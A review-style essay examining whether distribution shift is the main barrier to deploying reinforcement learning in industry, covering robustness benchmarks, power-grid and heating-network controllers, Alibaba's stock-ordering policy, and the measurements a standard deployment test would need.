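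Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores, and combining the shifts lowered scores more than any single shift did. Of the individual shifts, changed dynamics did the most damage in both tasks. The next most harmful on Hopper was a delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds, which lowered the score by about two thirds because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. For the arm, the next most harmful was moving the goal by 25 centimetres, which lowered the score by about a quarter.

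The arm's result is partly due to extreme settings. Joint damping ranged from a fiftieth of normal to 1,800 times normal, and perhaps no controller would do well over such a range. The Hopper settings were much milder, with masses within about 20% of normal and motor strength within 16%, so Hopper's failure is more worrying for anyone planning to use such a policy on a real robot.

A policy can complete its task under shift and still exceed its safety budget. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer without pushing its joints to their limits more often than the budget allowed. They tested it under 14 conditions outside the training range, with three training seeds instead of five. DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but DR-PPO stayed within the safety budget in 0% of episodes and SPiDR-PPO in 84%.

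DR-PPO uses domain randomisation and was trained without a safety constraint, so its violations are unsurprising. More importantly, they did not show up in its task score. SPiDR-PPO also trains in randomised simulators, but it predicts the next state under several versions of the physics and adds to the estimated safety cost wherever the predictions disagree. It therefore applies the uncertainty penalty to safety instead of reward. The penalty did not reduce task success here, which is a counterexample to the claim that caution always reduces performance.

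A similar mismatch appeared in a test on a simulated humanoid robot. The two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

### Following performance over time

An average over a whole test can hide a decline. A policy that scores 10 in every episode has the same average as one that falls steadily from 15 to 5. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early protocol that treats a policy's scores as a time series.

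If the tester controls the shift, the protocol introduces it halfway through the test and compares the result with a control run that has no shift. The effect is a *difference in differences*:

$$(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{shifted}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{control}}.$$

If the score falls from 20 to 12 in the shifted run and from 20 to 19 in the control run, the effect of the shift is −7. In a deterministic simulator with the same random seed, the two runs are identical until the shift begins, so the shift must cause any later difference. The tester adds up these differences to get the cumulative loss.

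If the tester can't control the shift, the protocol forecasts the next 100 episodes with *Holt's damped trend method*, which continues the recent trend but gradually flattens it. The protocol uses ten random seeds and 99% prediction intervals. One algorithm counts as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared PPO with A2C, another standard algorithm, on Atari games with deliberately altered images. When every image after the halfway point was altered, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. When the alterations came at random, PPO's forecast performance was higher in most games, apparently because it recovered between them. So the better choice depends on whether the disturbance is constant or intermittent.

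Another test used a group of five agents that jointly control a simulated power system. Replacing one or two of them with agents trained in another group had little effect on performance, but replacing three caused a sharp drop. Replacing just one with an untrained agent caused an even larger drop.

The version with a control run is the stronger part of the protocol. The forecasts assume the recent trend will continue, so they can't predict a shift that hasn't started. The overlap test is also crude, because a prediction interval covers the spread of future scores, which may stay wide however much data the tester collects. The intervals for two policies can therefore overlap even when their average scores reliably differ.

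### Scoring recovery

Some agents keep learning after deployment, and for them the speed of recovery matters as well as the initial loss. Wibowo and colleagues combine several measurements into a *shift adaptation score*, or SAS. They first scale performance to lie between 0 and 1. Z_pre and Z_post are the averages over a window before and a window after the shift, Z_min is the lowest value after it, and Z_end is the value at the end of the later window. The first step combines the two averages:

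$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}}+\frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}}).$$

The score is then

$$\mathrm{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})},$$

where H is the length of the later window, T_rec is the time taken to reach a chosen target, and Δ_rec is the rise from Z_min to Z_end. If the agent never reaches the target, T_rec equals H.

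Suppose an agent averages 0.9 before a shift and 0.6 after it, drops as low as 0.3, ends at 0.8 and never reaches a target of 0.9. Z_final is 0.6 + (0.4 / 1.4) × 0.3 ≈ 0.69. The score is √(0.69 × 0.8) / (1 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.74 / 1.1 ≈ 0.67.

Oddly, the formula can give a higher score to an agent that loses more performance. An agent that averaged only 0.6 before the shift and then performed the same as the first agent would lose less but score lower, at 0.63. If the first agent had dropped to 0.1 instead of 0.3, with the same average and endpoint, its score would have risen to 0.70, because a deeper fall makes the recovery larger. The separate measurements are more informative than the total, and Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting them alongside it.

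They applied the score to three algorithms on a 30×30 grid, where an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. DQN learns Q-values, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. After 250 of 400 episodes, one of the five components of the interaction changed, and the agents kept learning. The table gives the average score over five runs.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
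| The agent's view moves by one cell in each direction | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Obstacles start to move | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| The agent starts on a different side | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Rounding of the network's outputs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Different rewards and penalties | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

No algorithm was best under every shift. When the obstacles started to move, DQN ended with a success rate of 91% and PPO with 40%. When the view moved, DQN ended with 61% and PPO with 90%. The scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

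The algorithms were also at different stages of learning. Just before the shift, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. The target for recovery was 90%, so A2C and PPO had to perform better than ever before to reach it. PPO was still improving, so some of its apparent adaptation may be learning that would have happened without the shift.

Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of each shift separately, as the change from the last value before it to the first value after it. In this experiment the change never exceeded 0.02. It could not have, because each value was the success rate over the previous 50 episodes, which one episode can change by at most 0.02. DQN's average change when it started on a different side was exactly −0.02, which implies that it failed the first new episode in all five runs. For a frozen policy, the first episodes are what matter,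 because it cannot recover by learning.

### Two power grids

Unlike most robotics benchmarks, tests on industrial problems also show whether a learned policy does better than a simple rule. Two studies from 2026 concern electricity networks.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati et al., 2026) trains a controller for a local grid in northern Germany. The grid's layout is real, but the operating data are synthetic and represent a future with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. When voltages or line loads exceed their limits, the controller cuts solar output or demand. It can observe and control only 10% of the connection points. The learned policy acts only when a separate classifier detects a violation.

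With an accurate model of the grid, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%. Measurement noise based on the manufacturer's stated accuracy hardly changed this. Errors with a standard deviation of 5% in the assumed properties of the power lines did more harm, but the controller still removed most of the violations. In that test, the policy trained on the wrong model and then ran on the correct one, as it would when moving from a simulator to a real grid.

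The 98.9% is relative to doing nothing, so it doesn't show how much a crude rule, such as cutting every controllable unit equally, would achieve. Hoppe and colleagues also compare the controller with an optimiser that can see the whole grid, which is a demanding benchmark for how much power the controller cuts. The data consist of 35,040 quarter-hours from one simulated year, divided into training, validation and test sets. If neighbouring quarter-hours ended up in different sets, many test cases would closely resemble training cases, and the nominal result would look better than it should.

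*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified transmission network with 36 substations and 59 lines. Hu and colleagues trained five PPO policies to set generator output and reconnect lines, giving them the true demand at every point. They then froze the policies and gave them either an uncorrected forecast of demand, a forecast corrected with noisy measurements, or the true demand. In a stress test, they made demand deviate from its usual level 1.4 times as much as before. A full run lasts 3,000 five-minute steps, or about ten days.

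| Information about demand | Return, nominal | Return, stressed | Full runs, stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 2,769 | 2,473 | 90% |
| Corrected forecast | 2,859 | 2,751 | 96% |
| True demand | 2,913 | 2,809 | 98% |

Under nominal conditions, every run reached the end, regardless of the demand information the policy received. In the scenarios shared by both tests, the stress reduced the return by 5.2% with either true demand or the corrected forecast, and by 9.6% with the uncorrected forecast. Roughly half of the larger loss therefore came from poor information rather than the heavier swings in demand. Correcting the forecast made the frozen policy more robust without retraining.

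The simple baseline outperformed the learned policy in nominal runs. This rule sets generation to match demand minus renewable output, then adds or removes up to 100 megawatts to bring the grid's storage back towards half full. Given the true demand, it completed every nominal run with an average return of 2,952, compared with 2,913 for PPO. A version that ignored storage scored 839, so most of the rule's return came from the storage adjustment. Hu and colleagues ran the stress test only on the learned policies, so it is unclear whether the rule would still outperform them when demand became more volatile.

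## Is shift the main barrier to industrial use?

If a grid operator's simple rule works as well as the one in Hu and colleagues' study, the operator has little reason to install a learned policy, even if conditions never change. Still, researchers often blame shift for the scarcity of industrial applications. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theory text, lists environmental uncertainty and the *sim-to-real gap* (the difference between a simulator and the real system) as the usual obstacles to deployment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that have little data and interact with people, identifies changes in the deployment environment and a shortage of data from exploration as the two central challenges.

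Reviews of particular industries describe the barriers in more detail, and they disagree about which matters most.

### What the industrial reviews counted

*Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt, 2026) provides the most informative count. It reviews 196 publications from 2018 to 2024, found by searching three databases, on decisions such as when to release an order to the factory and which job a machine should take next. It sorts them by how close each came to a working factory. About 87% used a simulator with synthetic data, 10% used a simulator with real industrial data, and only 3%, or about six studies, connected a trained policy to a physical testbed. None of the 196 publications reported a policy that ran a live production system over a sustained period.

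*Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) covers industries such as chemicals, steel and food, which mix, heat and react materials instead of assembling parts. The reviewers used PRISMA, a standard procedure for finding and screening studies, to narrow 192 records to 62 studies. Most of these studies tested policies mainly in simulation, but the review's statistics don't include a figure for tests on real plants.

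*Human–AI Collaboration in Risk- and Uncertainty-Aware Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Khemlichi, Idrissi Khamlichi and Elhaj Ben Ali, 2026) reviews 57 studies, selected from 434 records, of agents that divide money among assets. It records whether each study included trading costs and whether it tested different market conditions, but not whether anyone had traded real money with the agent.

Two other reviews are narrative surveys without a systematic count. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) covers the operation of whole chemical processes, from reactors to supply chains. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focuses on controllers and on work from the last five years.

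| Review | Field | Studies | Tests on real systems | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayerhoff and Schmidt | Production planning | 196 | 3% on testbeds, none in sustained live use | Immature training environments first; also data access, integration with plant software, safety assurance and cooperation with workers; weak evaluation makes all of these worse |
| Paz Ramos and Busboom | Process industries | 62 | A minority, no figure | Moving from simulation to plants comes first in a list; then safety guarantees, sample efficiency, explainability and benchmarks |
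| Bloor and colleagues | Process systems engineering | No count | No count | Stability guarantees, constraints, the cost of data, and models that don't match the plant; no ranking |
| Devarakonda and colleagues | Chemical process control | No count | No count | Safety gets the most emphasis; also sample efficiency, generalisation, uncertainty and incomplete observations |
| Khemlichi and colleagues | Portfolio management | 57 | Not recorded | Changing markets, uncertainty estimates that don't affect risk limits, weak evaluation, governance |

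Only the portfolio review starts from changing conditions, but its main finding is about how researchers build the agents. Of the 55 studies with enough detail, 5 (9%) let the agent's uncertainty change a risk limit or the size of an investment. Another 38 (69%) treated risk and uncertainty separately, and the remaining 12 estimated uncertainty but did not use it to set risk limits. The search terms included "risk" and "uncertainty", so the share among all portfolio agents is probably below 9%. With so few examples, the review can't show whether uncertainty-aware agents would still work after a market shift.

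Mayerhoff and Schmidt call the maturity of the training environment the "primary bottleneck". This is partly a claim about shift, because a policy trained without noise, delays or missing data will encounter all three in a factory. But they also trace poor simulators to data being owned by different departments and to software systems that record the same kind of event in different ways. They write that the barrier has several connected causes rather than a single missing component.

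Paz Ramos and Busboom list the sim-to-real gap first among their priorities but don't say the list is ranked. They propose running pilots on physical systems to address it. Here "gap" mostly means that few people have tried moving policies out of simulation, whereas robotics researchers usually mean a measured loss of performance after the move. The 87% of production studies that stayed in synthetic simulation are evidence only of a lack of trials, not of policies failing in factories.

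Other surveys don't put shift first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (2025) lists sample efficiency, safety and robustness, interpretability, transfer to new tasks, and integration as common challenges.

These are all reviews of published research, so they mostly reflect what researchers believe is stopping firms from using reinforcement learning. Mayerhoff and Schmidt suggest that future reviews add interviews with experts. Firms that use a learned policy may also have commercial reasons not to describe it publicly. The absence of live systems among 196 papers is therefore good evidence about research up to 2024 but weaker evidence about what factories use.

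### The argument for shift

The argument that shift is the main barrier has five steps:

1. Industrial conditions drift.
2. Learned policies get worse when conditions drift.
3. The policies' uncertainty estimates don't give reliable warnings.
4. No accepted test shows a plant owner how much is at stake.
5. Firms therefore don't deploy learned policies.

There is little doubt that industrial conditions drift. Paz Ramos and Busboom mention that ore properties vary in mining, and that polishing machines in semiconductor plants behave differently from one run to the next. In energy systems, equipment loses efficiency, owners add components, and electricity suppliers change their pricing.

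However, drift is also one of the reasons for using reinforcement learning in industry. Many plants use *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans ahead with a mathematical model and replans at every step. The model becomes inaccurate as the plant ages. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Li in which a learning agent keeps updating such a model to reflect changes like the decline of a catalyst. In semiconductor polishing, Paz Ramos and Busboom report that controllers combining reinforcement learning with conventional methods handled drift better than the conventional methods alone, though the combined controllers' stability under drift still needs systematic testing.

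### A heating network in simulation and in reality

The simulated tests described earlier show that shifts can reduce a policy's return, but there are far fewer measurements on industrial equipment. One comes from the ETA Research Factory, a testbed at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses what went wrong there.

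The factory's high-temperature heating network has a boiler, a heat store and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce both heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the policy chooses one of three settings for each of the four components, which gives 81 combinations. The policy trained with PPO in a detailed simulator. Over a two-day check, the simulator's electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measured totals, respectively.

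The researchers compared the policy with the factory's usual rule-based controller, first over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real network:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
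| Mean runtime of heat and power units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the policy cut operating costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules and missed the target temperature by three times as much. But it remained stable, and it caused much less extra wear than in simulation.

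It is unclear how much of the lost advantage came from the simulator's errors. The real runs started from different states, and the three real days may have differed in other ways from the 90 simulated ones. Simulating the same three days from the same starting states would help separate these effects.

Some of the policy's faults were already present in the simulator. It never used the second heat and power unit, it kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, and it did not take advantage of changes in the price of electricity. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the researchers had formulated the problem:

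- The policy received no forecasts, so it had little basis for anticipating favourable prices.
- The reward combined money with quantities that have no price, such as missed temperatures, and the weights may have given too little support to long-term savings.
- The discount factor gave too little weight to later rewards.

The discount factor matters so much here because the steps are short, with 240 decisions in twelve hours. A saving twelve hours away would count for only 9% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but 79% with 0.999.

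A perfect simulator would not have corrected any of these choices. Lademann and colleagues discuss seven groups of difficulties, including the choice of actions, incomplete observations and operators' reluctance to accept unfamiliar behaviour. Simulator errors belong to only one group. Still, that group takes a lot of work to address, because each major change to the plant may require an updated simulator, a retrained policy and another search for good training settings.

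*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) argues that existing work on robust policies leaves the causes of the mismatch between simulation and reality largely unaddressed. It proposes specifying how the factory executes and measures the policy's decisions.

### Learned and conventional controllers

A plant owner has to choose between a learned policy and the controller already in place, which may also perform worse under shift. If the performance of both drops by 10%, shift is no reason to prefer the old controller.

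*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared four deep reinforcement learning methods with linear-quadratic integral control (LQI). LQI uses a linear model of the system to calculate the actions that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, and it also corrects persistent errors. The learned controllers trained on the same objective. The four test systems were one that initially responds in the wrong direction, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and a small quadrotor.

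LQI remained competitive in accuracy, simplicity and reliability under several conditions. But when the controls reached their physical limits and the system also behaved in ways the model didn't include, LQI became unstable, while all four learned controllers stayed stable. Learned controllers also flew the real quadrotor stably, even though it differed from training.

This result contradicts the idea that learned controllers always cope worse with unexpected conditions. It is weaker evidence that they would outperform a plant's existing controller. Standard LQI ignores the limits of the controls when it calculates an action, whereas MPC accounts for them, and Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that MPC is arguably a stronger baseline for such problems. They also used the same LQI weights on every system instead of tuning them for each one. Their comparison does show that whether shift is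 a reason to avoid reinforcement learning depends on which controller would be used instead.

### Alarms, guarantees and tests

In the tests described earlier, uncertainty estimates often stayed low or rose too late under shift. Some plants can manage without them. In the ETA factory, the rule-based controller takes over from the policy whenever the temperature in the middle of a storage tank leaves a fixed range, for example 45 to 85 °C during production, regardless of the policy's own uncertainty. The temperature changes slowly, so the controller has time to bring it back into range.

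A limit on a measured quantity works less well when failure is fast, and it doesn't detect a policy that is safe but wasteful. The ETA policy could have kept costing more than the rules for months without crossing a temperature limit. A reliable uncertainty estimate might reveal this loss, but comparing energy bills would too.

Safety can also be a barrier without any shift. Bloor and colleagues point out that constrained reinforcement learning usually limits violations only on average, which is rarely enough for engineering systems. A reactor that overheats in one batch out of a hundred would be unacceptable even if conditions stayed the same as in training. The owner therefore needs evidence of safety under nominal conditions too. Standard reinforcement learning also doesn't provide the stability guarantees that process engineers expect.

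The lack of an accepted test has the broadest support of the five steps. Mayerhoff and Schmidt found that studies differ so much in their simulated factories, disturbances, baselines and measures that it is hard to tell a better method from an easier scenario. Paz Ramos and Busboom ask for standard benchmarks. Agyei and colleagues see the lack of a clear, quantified understanding of what learned controllers can do as a key reason industry hasn't widely adopted them. The library of shift tests by Chen and colleagues is a foundation for new applications, but its scores compare algorithms and don't measure how much a change would cost a plant owner.

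A firm that can try a policy on a small part of its business has less need for a standard test, as an online retailer has shown.

### Stock orders at Alibaba

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that, by October 2025, was ordering stock for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its consumer shopping platform. The policy covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse combinations. It outputs a single order quantity, with no estimate of its own uncertainty. Four features of the problem and the design help explain why it could still work at this scale.

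Xie and colleagues assume that an order changes the stock but not how many customers want the product. If customers wanted 15 units on some past day, the simulator can calculate what would have happened with 10 units in stock or with 40. It needs only simple arithmetic and a record of demand. When a product sold out, Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time at which it ran out. The simulator also treats delivery times as fixed, although they vary in practice. In Alibaba's experience, easier training was worth more than extra realism would have been. This is evidence against making simulator fidelity a general priority, although it may not apply to factories with more complicated dynamics.

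**Building known rules into the policy.** The neural network doesn't choose the order directly. It sets a target for total stock, and the system orders the difference:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock on hand and on the way},\ 0).$$

If the target is 100 units, with 30 in the warehouse and 50 on the way, the policy orders 20. Under this *base-stock* rule, the policy is unlikely to place a large order when the warehouse is already full. The network calculates the target from five inputs: recent demand, longer-term past demand, short- and long-term forecasts, and a constant. It chooses a coefficient for each input, multiplies them, and adds up the results. If the four demand figures rise by 30% and the coefficients stay the same, the target rises by almost 30% without retraining. The shop in the earlier examples had no such adjustment.

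Alibaba aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so gradual changes in demand have limited time to make it outdated. The policy also receives information about promotions, seasons and social media trends.

A bad inventory order usually leads only to surplus stock or missed sales, so Alibaba could start with some of its products and watch the results. A chemical plant couldn't start with part of a reactor in the same way.

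Xie and colleagues do not describe shift as the main obstacle for Alibaba. The company had used reinforcement learning for some of its products since 2020, but the older system needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of algorithm scientists. Training was also very sensitive to its settings, which Xie and colleagues call a "dealbreaker" because a single trial of new settings took about 24 hours. The base-stock rule and the demand coefficients made tuning easier and allowed one model to serve every product.

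These changes may also have helped under a mild shift. Alibaba trained policies on data from July to September 2024 and tested them on data from February to April 2025. After ten tuning trials each, the unstructured version's share of out-of-stock days was 10.1 percentage points higher than the structured version's, and it held stock for 6.1 days longer. The test can't separate the effect of the later dates from that of limited tuning.

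The evidence from live use is encouraging but has gaps:

- In July 2024, Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Relative to the other 90%, the share of days ending without stock fell by 0.83 percentage points, and products spent 9.5 fewer days in storage. Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and unusually bad results tend to improve anyway, so this probably overstates the benefit.
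- In April 2025, the policy covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Compared with a simulation of the previous methods under the same real delays, it reduced storage time by one day for imports and two days for domestic products, with no distinguishable change in how often they ran out. Alibaba estimates the saving in the cost of capital at 13.3 million yuan a year.
- In July and August 2025, imported products spent about 20% less time in storage than a year earlier. The comparison covers periods of retraining but doesn't control for other changes between the two years. These are also calm months without major promotions, so it says little about how the policy would handle a sudden shock.

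DeepStock is a clear counterexample to the claim that shift prevents firms from deploying learned policies. Xie and colleagues also cite deep-learning inventory systems at Amazon and JD.com. A chemical plant is a harder case because its past temperatures depended partly on past actions, so engineers can't replay them under a different policy. They need a model of the plant, which can become outdated as the plant changes.

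### A barrier that makes the others harder to judge

Shift could reasonably be called the main barrier if removing it would lead to more deployments than removing any other barrier, but nobody has shown that it would. A policy that tolerated every shift would still need access to plant data, a connection to the plant's control system, evidence that it stays within safety limits, and better performance than the existing rules. Alibaba expanded its system after making training and maintenance easier, without adding an uncertainty estimate.

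There is a better case for a narrower claim, that unknown losses under shift make it hard to judge whether the other barriers are worth removing. The ETA figures can illustrate this. Imagine a plant with the same costs per kWh and an annual output of 10 million kWh. If the simulated saving of 1.6 cents carries over, the policy saves €160,000 a year. If the plant gets the real result instead, the policy loses €30,000. Suppose that integration, data collection and maintenance cost another €100,000 a year. With p as the probability that the saving carries over, the project pays for itself only if

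$$160{,}000\,p - 30{,}000\,(1-p) > 100{,}000,$$

which requires p to be above 68%. If easier integration cut the yearly cost to €20,000, a probability of 26% would be enough.

The owner therefore needs less confidence when integration is cheaper, and a good test under shifted conditions improves the estimate of p. Which one matters more depends on the plant. If the costs are €100,000, an owner who thinks p is between 30% and 90% can't make a sound decision without more evidence. If they are €20,000, the same owner can go ahead without a test, as long as the worst outcome is only a higher energy bill.

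A test could also show that p is 40%. The owner facing the higher cost should then keep the old controller, and the test would be useful even though it led to one fewer deployment.

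## What a standard deployment test would have to measure

To help an owner estimate p, a deployment test has to measure more than average return. It should specify each shift and its severity, check the calibration of the agent's forecasts, and total the losses from its decisions. It should also count safety violations, check whether warnings come early enough for a fallback to help, and track how performance recovers.

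Three recent works include features that most robotics benchmarks lack. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) compares inventory controllers, and *SkillChain-Gym* (Sanoja, 2026) compares production planners during disruptions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration over whole runs of language-model agents. The table lists them with four earlier examples.

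| Source | Shift and severity | Calibration | Decision cost | Safety violations | Warning and fallback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, four levels | No | Return only | Two robot tasks | No | No |
| Wibowo and colleagues | Component, no common scale | No | Success rate only | No | No | Yes |
| Mittag and colleagues | Nine faults | No | No | No | Delay only, no fallback | No |
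| Ghaleb and colleagues | Kinds of shift | Yes | Success, interventions, time | Collisions | Yes | No |
| Barati and Hu | Scenarios, no severity scale | No | Profit | No | No | No |
| Sanoja | Start, length, size, visibility | No | Cost | Infeasible actions | No | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Yes, at every step | No | No | No | After an agent's first error |

Calibration is the largest gap. Ghaleb and colleagues come closest to a full test, but they studied only one simulated robot arm, whose policy learned from demonstrations. Chen and colleagues compare their library with six other suites on the kinds of shift and the number of robust algorithms, but not on calibration, warnings or recovery. Together, the seven rows address every requirement, but with different tasks and agents, so they can't show whether any one agent would meet all six.

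### Inventory control when demand changes

The *gym-invmgmt* benchmark simulates a supply chain for 30 periods. In each period, a controller decides how much to order along every link between suppliers, factories, distributors and a shop. The 22 core scenarios vary the network, the pattern of demand, and whether customers wait for out-of-stock goods or leave. Barati and Hu ran each scenario with ten random seeds and scored profit as a percentage of what an oracle that knows future demand would earn.

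| Controller | Information about demand | Steady demand | Changing demand | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic optimiser | Demand model | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Stochastic optimiser | Past demand only | 92% | 61% | 66% |
| Stock-target rule | Demand model | 88% | 67% | 72% |
| PPO with a transformer network | Demand model | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| Imitation of an expert (DAgger) | Past demand only | 95% | 33% | 53% |

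With steady demand, the imitation policy earned 95% and PPO 74%, so a company that tested only with steady demand would prefer the imitation policy. With changing demand, the imitation policy earned 33% and PPO 77%.

Part of that difference may come from the information each controller had rather than from training. The optimiser kept almost all of its profit when it had the correct demand model, and lost a third of it when it had only past demand. But Soft Actor-Critic did worse with more information, earning 60% without the demand features and 40% with them, which Barati and Hu attribute to unstable training. A standard test should therefore state what information each controller receives and give the baselines the same information.

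It should also state what the training covered. The PPO policy trained on randomly varied demand patterns, so its 77% shows that it can handle a range of conditions but not how it responds to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues do this better. Of the 31 conditions in their humanoid robot test, two are nominal, six lie inside the training range, eighteen lie on its boundary and five lie beyond it.

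The best learned policy beat the stock-target rule by only three percentage points. Its main advantage over the informed optimiser was speed, at 0.23 seconds per episode instead of 7.7. For a company with many thousands of products, that speed could matter more than the lost profit.

In eight scenarios, the controller's mistakes change demand. Each period with a shortage cuts average demand by 10%, and each period without one raises it by 1%, within fixed limits. It takes about 10.6 good periods to make up for one bad one, so demand tends to shrink unless at least 91.4% of periods pass without a shortage. A test that replays a fixed record of past demand would not show this loss of demand.

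A policy can also make a profit while failing to serve customers. Barati and Hu tested a policy on four supply networks it hadn't been trained on. It earned 41% to 84% of the profit of a simple rule, but it didn't reliably deliver goods to the new shops. Reporting unmet demand for each shop would have shown this.

### Whether performance recovers

*SkillChain-Gym* simulates a small factory with four workers, two products and three skills over 60 shifts. Workers need the right certificate to make a product. Their skills fade without practice, but training uses hours that could go to production. Simulated disruptions include demand spikes, absences and a new product that needs a skill nobody has.

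Sanoja counts a factory as recovered when its backlog returns to the level before the disruption. After a surprise product launch, demand required 30 hours of labour per shift. Only 3 of 50 runs recovered with exactly 30 hours of capacity, compared with 38 at 31 hours and 49 at 32 hours. An average recovery time at 30 hours would be misleading because it would leave out the 47 runs that never recovered. The test should report those runs separately. It should also report the spare capacity, since a controller can't clear a backlog without it.

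The ranking of planners also depended on whether the forecast included the launch. When it did, a planner that trained workers in response to expected shortages beat a fixed 80-hour training plan in all 50 runs. When the launch was a surprise, the same planner beat the 80-hour plan in 23 runs and lost to it in 27, and it lost to a fixed 40-hour plan in 49 of 50. The fixed plans had an unfair advantage because their design assumed knowledge of which skills could become critical. Even so, the result is a good reason to test announced and unannounced changes separately.

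One simple planner never trained anyone, so its service level fell to 88% even without a disruption as certificates lapsed partway through the run. A shorter test could have ended before that happened. Sanoja tested only hand-written rules, so the benchmark has so far contributed measures of recovery but no evidence about learned policies.

### Calibration over a whole episode

A forecast can be calibrated for each day but badly wrong about a month. Suppose a shop's 90% intervals contain demand on 90% of days. If the misses are independent, the probability of a 30-day month with no misses is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the misses all fall in the same months, that probability can be as high as 90%. Daily coverage is the same in both cases, so if an agent forecasts its return over an episode, the test has to check that forecast separately.

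Lin and colleagues ran this kind of check on language-model agents, which solve a task in several steps by calling tools and reading the results. At each step, the agent stated the probability that it would complete the whole task. The researchers grouped similar probabilities and compared each group's average probability with its success rate. They call the weighted average of the absolute gaps the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*.

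On 300 questions that required looking up documents, one model had an overall calibration error of 0.125, but the direction of the error changed between steps. At the first step, the agent's stated probability was 17 percentage points too low on average. By the sixth step, it was 32 points too high among the few runs still going. Recalibrating all steps together reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, and a fallback would rely on the estimate most in those late steps.

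The same drift appeared in simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps. One model's overall confidence went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten. Its confidence in individual steps was too low throughout, so neither estimate could replace the other.

The researchers also compared the agents with a forecaster that used only the number of steps elapsed. On the household tasks, this forecaster beat the agents' stated probabilities on every measure, because failing runs tend to last longer. Another model's stated probabilities were worse than chance at separating successes from failures. Recalibration reduced that model's calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly every run the same probability, which is useless for deciding when to intervene. A test should therefore measure discrimination, using a metric such as AUROC, as well as calibration.

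Some of the protocol carries over directly to reinforcement learning:

- Report whether the forecast is too high or too low at each stage of an episode.
- Compare it with a forecaster that knows only the elapsed time.
- Resample whole episodes, not single steps, to calculate confidence intervals.
- Switch off any fallback while checking calibration, because otherwise the agent's own uncertainty decides which steps remain in the data.

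### Violations, warnings and the scale of severity

The drawer-opening robot that almost always succeeded but never kept to its safety budget is reason enough to count violations separately.

Warnings need their own test because they can work over one range of conditions and fail just outside it. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates a robot policy to decline risky actions, aiming to keep violations below 5%. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and between 3.8% and 4.4% under three shifts. The calibration covered noise levels only up to 0.20, and the rate rose to 5.4% at 0.21 and 11.2% at 0.30. Testing at increasing severity until the violation rate exceeds the limit would show an owner how much margin there is.

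A test would also have to measure when an alarm goes off, because an alarm raised before the episode ends can still be too late. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, one model typically made its first error about a third of the way through an episode, with an average confidence of 86% in that action. It later undid the damage in 60% of these episodes, but only 10% ended in success, because the detour had used up much of the step budget.

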